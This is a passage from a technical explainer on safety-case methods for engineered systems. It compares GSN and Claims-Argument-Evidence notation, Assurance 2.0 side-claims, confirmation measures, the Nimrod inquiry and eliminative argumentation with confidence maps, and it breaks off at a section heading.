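The control-system tree has 20 boxes for three hazards and two protection systems. With 200 hazards, each needing a goal, a justification and a solution, one branch would have 600 boxes. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, warned in the mid-1990s that safety cases were becoming larger, more complex and more expensive. Denney and Whiteside (2012), in *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, give 490 to 660 pages as typical for a medium-sized North Sea oil platform. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) mentions an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents. Nobody can take in a diagram of that size at once, and an engineer who splits it across pages must keep track of where each arrow continues.

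One answer is to divide the argument into modules. The aerospace companies QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked York for this in 2000, to help certify modular aircraft electronics. For the control system, the supplier of the protection software could write G3 and everything below it as a separate module. The main safety case would repeat G3 word for word in a box that names the module. SCSC call this box an "away goal". The supplier could then revise the supporting argument without redrawing the main case, and could keep parts of that argument private to protect intellectual property.

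Modules make a new kind of mistake possible. If the supplier worked from a list of three hazards and the main case now has four, G3 would read the same in both places but refer to different lists of hazards. SCSC therefore tell authors to check that the contexts on both sides are compatible, as well as the wording of the goals. The main case's author cannot do this if the supplier keeps its context private.

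Denney and Whiteside keep the whole argument in one diagram but let readers hide parts of it. They add boxes that open and close, using AdvoCATE, a tool NASA developed. A closed box can stand for a finished branch, a series of strategies or a group of goals, and opening every box restores the ordinary diagram. They tried this on the safety case for Swift, an unmanned aircraft. One part of that case, generated by software that produces mathematical proofs, had been too detailed for people to read.

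One Swift example hides two goals that the developer considered unimportant: that the software had initialised the autopilot properly, and that the aircraft's current, previous and next waypoints were properly defined. Hiding them made the main argument much easier to follow. But the developer decides what counts as unimportant, and an assessor with little time may never open the box that contains them.

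Authors can also reuse the structure of earlier arguments. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid observed that engineers kept arguing for safety in the same ways, especially within one field. A pattern is a tree with blanks, such as "{hazard} is sufficiently mitigated", and with symbols for branches that the author may repeat, choose between or leave out. SCSC also allow an author to publish the pattern once with a table that fills in the blanks, so for 200 hazards the reader would have one small tree and a table with 200 rows.

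Two hundred similar branches are easier to check in this form, but SCSC note that readers may not be able to tell whether an empty cell is deliberate or a mistake. Patterns also include assumptions. SCSC's example pattern, for aircraft software, assumes that all system hazards have been correctly identified. An engineer who fills in the pattern for another system makes the same assumption, whether or not anyone has checked it for that system.

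### How widely engineers use GSN

In the 1990s, companies such as Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace tried GSN in pilot projects. By 2003, according to Kelly, it had been used in safety arguments for the Eurofighter's avionics, submarine propulsion, Swedish air traffic control and the extension of London's Jubilee Line. The University of York says the oil and gas, medical device, space and car industries followed between 2009 and 2013. In 2013 the university reported that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN. That figure came from Adelard, a firm that sells software for drawing GSN diagrams, and it covers one sector in one country.

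More recent evidence comes mainly from research. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) cites a survey that found 32 software tools with support for GSN. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviewed 51 studies of assurance cases for security, of which 27 suggested GSN, nine Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) and six text. *LLMs as Judges* describes GSN as the most used graphical notation, and *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) draws its diagrams in GSN because practitioners generally know it better. These sources agree on the ranking, but counts of research papers don't measure how often each notation is used in practice, and none of the sources gives the share of all safety cases written in GSN.

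## Claims-Argument-Evidence and its five kinds of argument step

A GSN author can draw an arrow from a claim to its evidence without writing down why the evidence is good enough. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) has a separate node for this explanation. The firm Adelard developed CAE. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby have since built a stricter method on it, called Assurance 2.0.

### From Toulmin's model to Adelard's notation

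The extra node corresponds to part of Toulmin's analysis of everyday argument, which has six elements in Rushby's list. The argument about Peterson the Swede can illustrate all six if we invent a backing and a rebuttal.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion the speaker wants others to accept | Peterson is not a Roman Catholic |
| Grounds | The facts offered in support | Peterson is a Swede |
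| Warrant | The reason why the grounds support the claim | Scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | Statistics on church membership in Sweden |
| Qualifier | How strongly the speaker asserts the claim | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the argument fails | Peterson's parents came from Poland |

Rushby thinks it unfortunate that Toulmin has had so much influence on safety cases. Toulmin had in mind subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not even agree on the premises, and he gave up the separation between reasoning and subject matter that makes formal logic easy to check. Rushby also mentions an experiment, with inconclusive results, in which people used Toulmin's scheme to judge the arguments in two made-up magazine articles.

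In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. The engineers writing the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it, so they decided that a safety case should include an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra say in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that Adelard based its approach on Toulmin and on experience with real safety cases, including early work in the 1980s on the protection system for the Sizewell B reactor. Adelard's engineers have also described their work as similar to Toulmin's but somewhat independent of it.

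*The SHIP Safety Case* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) described an early version of CAE from a European research project. Bishop and Bloomfield presented it to safety engineers in Birmingham in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998), and Adelard issued a manual. CAE's claims and evidence are the same as Toulmin's claims and grounds, and its argument node combines his warrant and backing. CAE has no qualifier, so a reader cannot tell from the diagram whether an author means "certainly" or "probably". It restates a rebuttal as a condition that must hold. Instead of writing "unless Peterson's parents came from Poland", the author would claim that they did not come from Poland.

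### A place for the warrant

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example of a claim. An evidence node refers to a document and usually summarises it. An argument node describes how the author intends to support the claim, for example "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards".

In the GSN tree for the control system, the fault tree analysis sits directly below the claim that H2 has a probability below one in a million per year. A CAE author would put an argument node between them, explaining why the calculated figure should hold for the real system. An assessor who knows that the two valves came from the same batch could use that node to challenge the step from the analysis to the claim, without disputing the claim itself or the analysts' arithmetic, both of which may be correct.

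The node also shows what kind of reasoning the author is using. Bishop and colleagues distinguish deterministic arguments, which apply fixed rules to reach a yes-or-no answer, from probabilistic ones and from qualitative ones, which rely on things like compliance with standards or the skill of the staff. Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and both to qualitative ones. The safety argument for the control system uses a deterministic argument (a formal proof) for H1, probabilistic arguments (fault trees) for H2 and H3, and a qualitative argument (process records) for the software.

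Adelard makes the argument node optional. An author may link a claim directly to its support if the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments*, which documents a tool for drawing such diagrams, gives the same rule. Omitting the node saves space, but authors decide what counts as straightforward, and they seldom doubt steps that seem obvious to them. Bishop and colleagues report that in software safety cases they often find only a tenuous link between the evidence and the claim.

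Without an argument node, readers supply their own reasons for a step. Rushby makes this criticism of GSN, and it applies equally to a CAE diagram without argument nodes. One assessor may assume that the fault tree for H2 covers shared defects. Another may assume that it does not, and that someone has tested the valves separately for those defects. Both could approve the case without discovering that they disagree. In Assurance 2.0, a claim therefore cannot link directly to another claim.

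### Five kinds of step

People can still write almost anything in an argument node. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives a small set of standard steps, or blocks, from a study of the structure of real cases. Each block normally has a side-claim, an extra claim that must hold for the step to be valid.

| Block | What the author does | Example | Side-claim |
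|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | The system is acceptably safe because every hazard stays within its limit | Staying within these limits is enough for acceptable safety |
| Substitution | Carries a claim over from one system or property to another | H1 cannot occur in the program because it cannot occur in the model | The model matches the program |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | All hazards are under control because H1, H2 and H3 are | There are no other hazards or dangerous combinations |
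| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Both valves fail in the same year with probability one in four million because each fails with probability one in two thousand | The failures are independent |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a document to a claim about what it reports | The analysts calculated a figure below one in a million for H2, according to their report | The report describes the current design |

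Decomposition is the easiest block to misuse. A program raises no runtime errors if none of its components does, provided the components do not interfere with one another. But Rushby points out that showing an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. The side-claim must therefore establish both that the list of parts is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole.

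Sometimes each part needs a different claim. In one of Rushby's examples, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, a total of 9. The argument therefore holds only if passing data between the subsystems takes no more than 1 millisecond. Adelard's list of things to decompose includes components, functions, operating modes and the system's environment. Rushby was surprised that it left out hazards, which are one of the most common ways to organise a safety argument.

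Having only five kinds of step also makes it easier to decide what to write next. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) adds a hand-shaped visual guide and software that generates part of the claim structure once the writer has picked a block.

### Side-claims in logic

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give every step between claims the same logical form. Let C be the parent claim, S₁ to Sₙ the subclaims and W the side-claim. With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the step is:

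W → ((S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C)

In words, if the side-claim is true, then the subclaims are enough to establish the parent claim. This is equivalent to:

(W ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C

Here the side-claim and the subclaims together imply the parent claim, so logically a side-claim is just another subclaim. It has its own position in the diagram because it is usually the condition people forget. In the algebra example from the GSN standard, where the author divided both sides by y, the side-claim would be that y is not zero.

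If there is a fourth hazard, the side-claim of the decomposition is false. The system may still be safe, because the fourth hazard may be harmless or someone may have dealt with it without recording it. But the argument no longer supports the claim that the system is safe.

Every step of this form is deductive. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Their main reason, which Rushby had given earlier, is that an inductive step leaves a gap. In CAE, an author who can name the gap writes a side-claim, which then needs evidence. Reviewers must also check that a subclaim means the same thing in the step that establishes it and the step that uses it.

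The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticize this way of reading arguments, which she thought misrepresented how people argue. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride" because they are judging safety cases rather than everyday debate. They don't expect mathematical certainty, since the premises of a safety case, and therefore its conclusion, are at best well supported.

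Nobody can meet this standard early in a project. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author who cannot yet make a step deductive should add the side-claim "something missing here" and leave it without evidence. Work can continue, and the unsupported node stays in the diagram as a reminder.

### What the evidence measures and what it shows

Evidence steps are different because a test report is a document and cannot logically imply anything about the world. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the move from evidence to claim into two steps. Evidence incorporation leads to a "measured claim", which states what the evidence is, and substitution then leads to a "useful claim", which states what the evidence means.

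Their standard example comes from aircraft software. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly tests exercise a program. Suppose a program closes a valve if the pressure is high or the operator presses a button. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The engineers write the tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

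In this substitution, the measured claim that the tests achieved full MC/DC coverage supports the useful claim that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that no input can cause to run. Tests cannot exercise unreachable code, so if there were any, the coverage would be incomplete. An author can cite a published account of the method for the details.

Each step has its own side-claim. The step to the measured claim requires showing that the engineers tested the right version of the program and that the coverage tool works. For the useful claim, somebody must show that the reasoning about coverage applies to this program. The sentence "Coverage testing shows that there is no unreachable code" combines the two steps, so an assessor may check the test report without considering that reasoning.

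Stating the measured claim precisely can also reveal that it is too weak. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an analyst tries to show that a system is reliable from the measured claim that it "passed N tests". Nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the analyst has to claim instead that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and had no other failures. If the test report does not support this stronger claim, it does not support the reliability claim either.

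Bloomfield and Rushby also retell a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage, but the figures came only from planes that had survived. They showed that a plane could survive heavy damage to the fuselage, and suggested that planes with badly damaged engines had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where the returning planes had no holes.

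### How much the evidence weighs

Evidence can fit a claim perfectly and still be nearly worthless, if people would expect to see the same evidence when the claim was false. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence with measures from confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses. One of these comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

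log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability if C is false. The result is zero if the two probabilities are equal, positive if E supports C, and negative if E counts against C.

Suppose the claim is that a program has no dangerous fault, and the evidence is that it passed its tests. A sound program would pass with probability 0.95, because the test equipment sometimes malfunctions. A faulty program would pass a thorough set of tests with probability 0.30 and a shallow set with probability 0.90. The invented figures below compare the two sets.

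| | Thorough tests | Shallow tests |
|---|---|---|
| P(E given C) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P(E given not C) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Ratio | 3.17 | 1.06 |
| Good's measure (base 10) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Confidence in C afterwards, starting from 90% | 96.6% | 90.5% |

The ratio is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1. The thorough tests raise them to 28.5 to 1 and the shallow tests to only 9.5 to 1. The shallow tests therefore give a final probability of 90.5%, which could reassure someone who didn't know it was already 90% before anyone ran a test. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby do not judge evidence by the final probability alone.

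The same question matters for H2, because an analyst who overlooks shared defects gets the same figure whether or not the valves have one. If a shared defect is the most likely reason the claim about H2 would be false, then P(E | not C) is nearly as high as P(E | C), and the fault tree is weak evidence for the claim until somebody has looked for such defects.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar case. Engineers have extensively checked the means of judging test results, but against the previous version of the system, and some requirements have changed since. For the changed requirements, the old check would have come out the same whether or not the means of judging is now sound, so it has no weight as evidence.

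Confirmation theory also helps in choosing further evidence. After a long series of successful tests, another success is expected, so it adds little. A different method, such as analysing the code without running it, could add more.

All these probabilities are human judgements. A team that wants to put its system into service may persuade itself that a faulty program would pass with probability 0.30 when 0.70 is more realistic. Using 0.70 would cut Good's measure from 0.50 to 0.13. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept "low", "medium" and "high" in place of numbers. The exercise may be useful mainly because it makes an author imagine that the claim is false and ask what the evidence would then look like, which people with confirmation bias tend not to do unprompted.

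### The control system in CAE

Rushby rewrote the control-system argument as a series of labelled text blocks and found two faults in it. The argument did not state the assumption that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, so he added it and labelled the step deductive. He then pointed out that this label was wrong, because the step did not consider that two hazards, each within its limits, might occur together and do something worse. He hoped reviewers would catch such a mistake, and thought they were obliged to look harder at a step labelled "deductive".

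Rushby's second criticism was that the original argument puts two claims side by side without connecting them. The first is that the developers built the software to the right integrity levels, which is a claim about method, and the second is that they dealt with the hazards. He guessed that the fault trees for H2 and H3 include rates of software failure, and that the integrity levels are meant to justify those rates, so he moved the software claims down to the fault trees. If the software can itself cause hazards, the argument would need a different structure, but the example does not contain enough information to tell whether it can.

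The CAE version below follows his revision. C marks a claim, W a side-claim, A an argument node and E evidence.

```
C1  The control system is acceptably safe
    A1  Concretion
        W1  A system is acceptably safe if all its hazards
            are eliminated or within the limits in reference Z
        C2  Every hazard is eliminated or within its limit
            A2  Decomposition over hazards
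                W2  The only hazards, alone or in combination,
                    are H1, H2 (catastrophic) and H3 (major)
                    A3  Evidence incorporation
                        E1  Hazard analysis (reference Y)
                C3  H1 can no longer occur
                    (branch not shown)
                C4  H2 has a probability below one in a million
                    per year
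                    A4  Substitution: from fault tree to system
                        W3  The fault tree includes every cause
                            of H2, including shared defects
                        W4  The primary protection software
                            meets level 4
                            A5  Evidence incorporation
                                E2  Development records
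                        C5  The fault tree gives a figure below
                            one in a million per year
                            A6  Evidence incorporation
                                E3  Fault tree analysis
                C6  H3 has a probability below one in a thousand
                    per year
                    (branch not shown; same form as C4)
```

In Holloway's outline, nobody had to claim that the list of hazards was complete. Here W2 is part of the decomposition, and the block would be incomplete without it. The hazard analysis, which was a background document in the GSN tree, is now evidence for a claim that an assessor can reject. The case is unfinished because W1 and W3 still have no evidence.

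The labels in the tree are only headings. The reasoning belongs inside the argument nodes, as ordinary prose, and A2 might contain a paragraph like this:

> Reference Z allows a catastrophic hazard no more than once in a million years and a major hazard no more than once in a thousand years. H2 and H3 are below these limits, and H1 can no longer occur. The analysts also examined every combination of the three hazards and found that none has worse effects than the hazards have separately. So if their list of hazards is complete, every hazard is eliminated or within its limit.

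The text of an argument node is a short essay in ordinary prose, which may cite a calculation or an outside document. A reader knows which claim it has to support and which statements it may rely on, and can see immediately if it is blank. But CAE replaces only part of the prose in a safety case, and the text inside the nodes can still have all the problems of badly written prose.

### CAE and GSN compared

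| GSN | CAE | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | None in meaning |
| Strategy | Argument | A strategy describes the approach; an argument node should also explain why the step is valid |
| Solution | Evidence | GSN draws a circle and CAE a rectangle, which in GSN means a claim |
| Justification | Prose inside the argument node | Optional in GSN; Assurance 2.0 requires it for every step |
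| Assumption | Side-claim, or a claim marked as an assumption | A side-claim needs support of its own |
| Context | Explanatory text attached to a claim | CAE has no separate symbol |
| Arrow from a claim to its support | Arrow from the support to the claim | Opposite directions |
| Pattern | Block | A pattern covers a whole argument and a block a single step |

The context row is the least settled. Rushby cites an analysis by Patrick Graydon, who found three ways to read a GSN context box labelled "control system definition". The box could be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, additional information, or just an explanation of a term. People who read the same box differently may approve different arguments. In CAE, an author who wants to assert that the system matches its definition has to write that as a claim.

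The last row affects how easily authors can state the conditions for using a standard argument. A side-claim can state the conditions for a single step, but the conditions for a complete argument about aircraft software are much harder to list. Rushby notes that GSN's patterns come with questions for the author to consider instead of a list of conditions.

GSN can express the same argument if the author adds a goal for the completeness of the hazard list, a strategy at every step and a justification beside every strategy. Adelard's drawing program supports both notations, and Rushby had heard that it was also the most widely used program for GSN. The notations differ mainly in what they let an author leave out. Basic CAE is not much stricter than GSN, since its argument node is also optional. Most of CAE's advantage comes from the rules of Assurance 2.0.

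### The cost, and whether real arguments can be deductive

The branch for H2, including the software, has nine nodes in the CAE tree, compared with five boxes for the same content in GSN. If the branches for H1 and H3 were drawn out in the same style, the whole tree would have 32 nodes instead of 20, not counting any support for W1 or W3. Every argument node also needs its paragraph of prose, which somebody has to write, check and revise when the system changes.

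Bloomfield and Rushby want to keep the tree small by moving technical material out of it. They discuss Holloway's example of a teenager who asks his father whether a friend, Tim, may drive him to a game. Holloway's argument that Tim is a safe driver covers his legal qualifications, his record, his reputation and any current circumstances that might affect his driving. Showing that these four topics are the right ones would require statistics on young drivers, which would swamp the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts write a separate "theory" of driving safety among young men. The argument about Tim would cite it, with side-claims that the theory is credible and applies to him.

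Other safety cases could then cite the same theory, so reviewers would not need to examine it from scratch each time. A new kind of system would have no such theory, so its developers would have to write one, and their assessors would have to check it as well as the tree. Assessors may also be less likely to ask whether a theory fits the case at hand if many people have already approved it.

Many engineers doubt that the steps can be deductive. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, much as Holloway does, and Toulmin's elements as still crucial to them. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Rushby accepts that a safety case as a whole is inductive and asks only that the steps above the evidence be deductive. Evidence never proves a claim about the world, so W2 remains uncertain however good the hazard analysis was.

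Step A4 shows how hard this is. W3, W4 and C5 could all be true and C4 still false. For example, the analysts might have taken the valves' failure rates from a catalogue that assumes clean water, when these valves carry acid. The author can add a side-claim that the rates suit the conditions, but there may always be another condition to add, as with the heated metal bar. Still, each side-claim records a doubt that the GSN tree left out, and an engineer who later changes the fluid in the valves will find the claim that needs reconsidering.

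Authors could also satisfy the rule without justifying the step. Any step becomes deductive if its side-claim is "If the subclaims are true, so is the parent claim", but this only moves all the doubt into a sentence that nobody knows how to test. The "something missing here" side-claim is about as empty, but it openly marks a gap and cannot stay in a finished case unless people accept the remaining risk. An assessor should therefore also ask what evidence would show a side-claim to be false.

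Rushby also considers the objection that subclaims strong enough to imply the parent claim may be harder to support. For example, proving that there are only three hazards is harder than proving that the analysts found three. He replies that if the designers cannot make a better argument for the system as it stands, they should change the system. This is good advice for the valves, because buying them from two manufacturers with different designs would make a shared defect less likely and W3 easier to support. It helps less with W2, because no change to the design can guarantee that the analysts have thought of every hazard.

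## How eliminative argumentation rules out doubts

An author who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. CAE's side-claims make the author state more conditions, but each of these also needs support. In eliminative argumentation, the author instead writes down reasons why a claim might be false or badly supported, and tries to show that these reasons do not hold. Its inventors wanted to explain how much confidence a safety case deserves. Their method is also a possible remedy for confirmation bias, which became a serious worry after the loss of the British Nimrod in 2006.

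### The Nimrod safety case

A Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe as hot as 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger went back decades, to the original design and later modifications. Yet the manufacturers had recently concluded in a safety case that the aircraft was safe.

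Haddon-Cave later told nuclear engineers, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the fatal one. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. His inquiry's report, the Nimrod Review (2009), blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He found a similar fault in military safety cases generally. The people who wrote them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why its hazards might make it unsafe, so the conclusion became a self-fulfilling prophecy.

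Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, takes a harsher view and would not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. Her reason, given in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, is that people can always find arguments and evidence that something is safe, whether it is or not, and will concentrate on the confirming evidence if their goal is to prove safety. She overstates the findings of the Nimrod investigation when she writes that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on safety cases. Haddon-Cave listed the safety case as one of seven factors, and he called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly.

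Leveson has also written, as quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. This comparison is weak evidence, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation. Her argument about bias does not depend on it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject some objections to them as resting on false premises but accept confirmation bias as a credible one. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

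Some engineers doubt that "bias" is the right word. In a mailing-list message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, White (2014) points out that nobody would start writing a safety case without expecting to argue that the system is safe. That expectation is harmless if the author still searches for problems, but on the Nimrod people relied on it instead of searching.

Leveson said in a 2020 talk that hazard analysis can help engineers find problems, but that using it to prove a system is safe is futile (reported by an attendee in *Safe by design?*, 2020). She concluded that engineers should work out safety requirements while they design the system, rather than evaluate its safety afterwards. Eliminative argumentation still involves evaluating safety, but it organises the evaluation around problems.

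### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety. A risk case would be "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). Like John McDermid and Tim Kelly at York, he thought a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where more work is needed.

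The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations in December 2009, but the new name was one of the four it rejected. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, the defence secretary thought that renaming safety cases would add confusion and that the ministry could achieve the same purpose without it. He accepted the new definition for military aviation but kept the old term. The panel reported that regulations on safety cases were in place, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter.

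The government also set up a new regulator, which gave senior operators personal responsibility for safety. Under the rules described by the UK Military Aviation Authority (2014), an aircraft may not fly unless the senior officer responsible for its type declares, based on its safety case, that all risks to life are at least tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An officer who has to sign personally has a reason to ask what could go wrong. But an author would still like the ALARP claim to be true and can collect support for it just as selectively as for the claim that the aircraft is safe, a problem that a new name would not have solved.

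### Confidence through eliminated doubts

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed a different way to argue, based on eliminative induction. In this form of reasoning, which they trace to Francis Bacon, people become more confident in a hypothesis as they identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later developed the idea, including a way to grade the support for a hypothesis.

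Suppose someone believes that all swans are white. If we judge a belief by counting favourable examples, every white swan on the village pond adds a little support. On the eliminative view, the tenth white swan adds nothing unless there was some reason to think it might differ from the other nine. Looking at swans in Australia would be more useful, because they might belong to another species, and Australia does have black swans.

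Goodenough and colleagues write a typical step in a safety argument like this:

if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters, or reasons for doubt. The dots at the end stand for exceptions nobody has thought of yet. The dots can never be removed, just as nobody can list every condition under which a heated metal bar fails to lengthen.

The researchers distinguish between justifying a claim and justifying belief in it. An ordinary safety case justifies the claim with evidence and an argument. To justify belief in the claim, an author must show which reasons for doubt have been eliminated and which remain.

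### Three kinds of defeater

The argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird" has a claim, a piece of evidence and an unstated inference rule, "If X is a bird, X can fly." Each of the three can be doubted.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | Tweety cannot fly |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | Tweety is not a bird, so the argument gives no reason to think that Tweety can fly |
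| Undercutting | The inference rule | Tweety is a young bird of a species that flies | Tweety may or may not be able to fly yet |

Only the rebutting defeater makes the claim false. If Tweety were a bat, the claim that Tweety can fly would still be true, because bats can fly, but the argument would have led to a true claim only by luck.

Undercutting defeaters are the hardest to recognise, because both the evidence and the claim may be true. Another example in the 2012 report is the argument that Harry must be a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If his parents were foreigners who had not settled there, his birthplace alone does not make him British, but he may have become British later, after living in the United Kingdom.

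An author can look for doubts in three places, one for each kind of defeater. Someone who can think of no reason why Tweety would be unable to fly may still question whether anyone has checked that Tweety is a bird.

### The procedure

The author records the argument in a confidence map, a diagram made up of claims, defeaters, inference rules and evidence. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "unless", and undermining defeaters begin with "but". The work can be set out in seven steps:

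1. State the claim.
2. List the rebutting defeaters, which are the things that would make the claim false.
3. Write out the inference rule for each step, even if it seems obvious.
4. Attach each piece of evidence to the doubt it is meant to remove.
5. Look for reasons why the evidence might be invalid and for conditions under which the rule would fail.
6. Repeat this for every new claim, and stop where no further doubt is credible.
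7. Leave the doubts that remain in the map, where they count as residual doubt.

Goodenough and colleagues found it illuminating to list doubts before thinking about how to remove them. An author who plans the answers first may leave out a doubt that has no good answer. Listing the doubts first also lets a reviewer add others before anyone has put work into a particular argument.

### A keypad on a medical device

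In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein demonstrate the method on a medical device with a keypad for entering settings. They start from a small GSN diagram whose top claim is that the designers have mitigated entry errors caused by the keypad. The argument covers three sources of error: pressing several keys at once, ambiguous markings, and "key bounce", in which one press registers twice. A design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors support the claim that the markings are unambiguous, and in GSN this evidence would complete the branch.

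The top of the confidence map looks like this, with simplified labels and slightly shortened wording. C is a claim, R a rebutting defeater, IR an inference rule and UC an undercutting defeater.

```
C1  Entry errors caused by keypad design are mitigated
    R1  Unless a user presses two keys by accident
    R2  Unless different users interpret the markings
        differently
    R3  Unless one press of a key registers twice
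    IR1 If all identified design errors are mitigated,
        C1 is true
        UC1  Unless not all relevant design errors
             have been identified
```

The GSN diagram did not contain the rule IR1. Once the author writes the rule down, the word "identified" is easy to notice, and UC1 follows almost immediately. The control-system argument had the same gap in its list of hazards.

To remove R2, the author must show that the markings are unambiguous. In the next part of the map, E stands for evidence and UM for an undermining defeater.

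```
C2  Keypad markings are unambiguous
    R4  Unless analysis of the design reveals ambiguities
        E1  Design review that found no ambiguities
            UM1  But the reviewed design is not the
                 current design                   [removed]
    IR2 If a review finds no ambiguities, C2 is true
        UC2  Unless the review process was
             deficient                            [removed]
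             C3  The review followed accepted practice
    R5  Unless users made errors because the markings
        were ambiguous
        E2  Logs that show no user errors
            UM2  But the logs are inaccurate      [removed]
    IR3 If users made no errors, C2 is true
        UC3  Unless there were too few trials to
             meet every situation that would
             expose an ambiguity                  [removed]
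        UC4  Unless the users were atypical       [open]
        UC5  Unless the conditions were atypical  [open]
```

R4 and R5 are two ways people could discover that C2 is false. Experts might notice an ambiguity when they examine the design, or users might make mistakes because of one. The design review answers R4 if the reviewers looked at the current design. They might also have done the review badly, but C3 answers this doubt because they followed accepted practice for reviewing how people interact with devices. The researchers have no doubts about C3, so they stop there.

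The logs answer R5 in the same way. But even accurate logs from many trials would not show that the markings are clear to everyone. If the users in the trials were young engineers in a bright office, an older nurse on a dark ward might still confuse two keys, and the logs would not show the problem. UC4 and UC5 record these doubts about the users and the conditions, and the researchers leave both open. They have eliminated four of the six most specific doubts, which they write as 4|6.

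A team with open doubts can collect more evidence, in this case by repeating the trials with nurses on a ward at night. If the evidence turns out badly, the team can fix the system or narrow the claim. In the 2012 report's example, a system sometimes fails at low temperatures, so the developers could tell users not to operate it below freezing. A similar restriction would work badly for a keypad that nurses need at night. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) adds the option of accepting both the problem and lower confidence in the claim. Whoever approves the device can at least see which doubts they are accepting.

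The map is harder to read than the GSN diagram. "Unless not all relevant design errors have been identified" contains two negatives, and removing that doubt adds a third. Even the inventors lost track, writing that two reasons remain for doubting that IR3 is false when they mean doubting that it is true. The same slip in a safety case would reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The 2012 version expressed each doubt about the evidence as a positive claim, such as "Test results are for the current system". This wording is easier to read and has much the same logical content as a doubt, introduced by "but", that the author has ruled out. However, it may lead the author to look for support again, which the negative wording is meant to prevent.

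### When to stop

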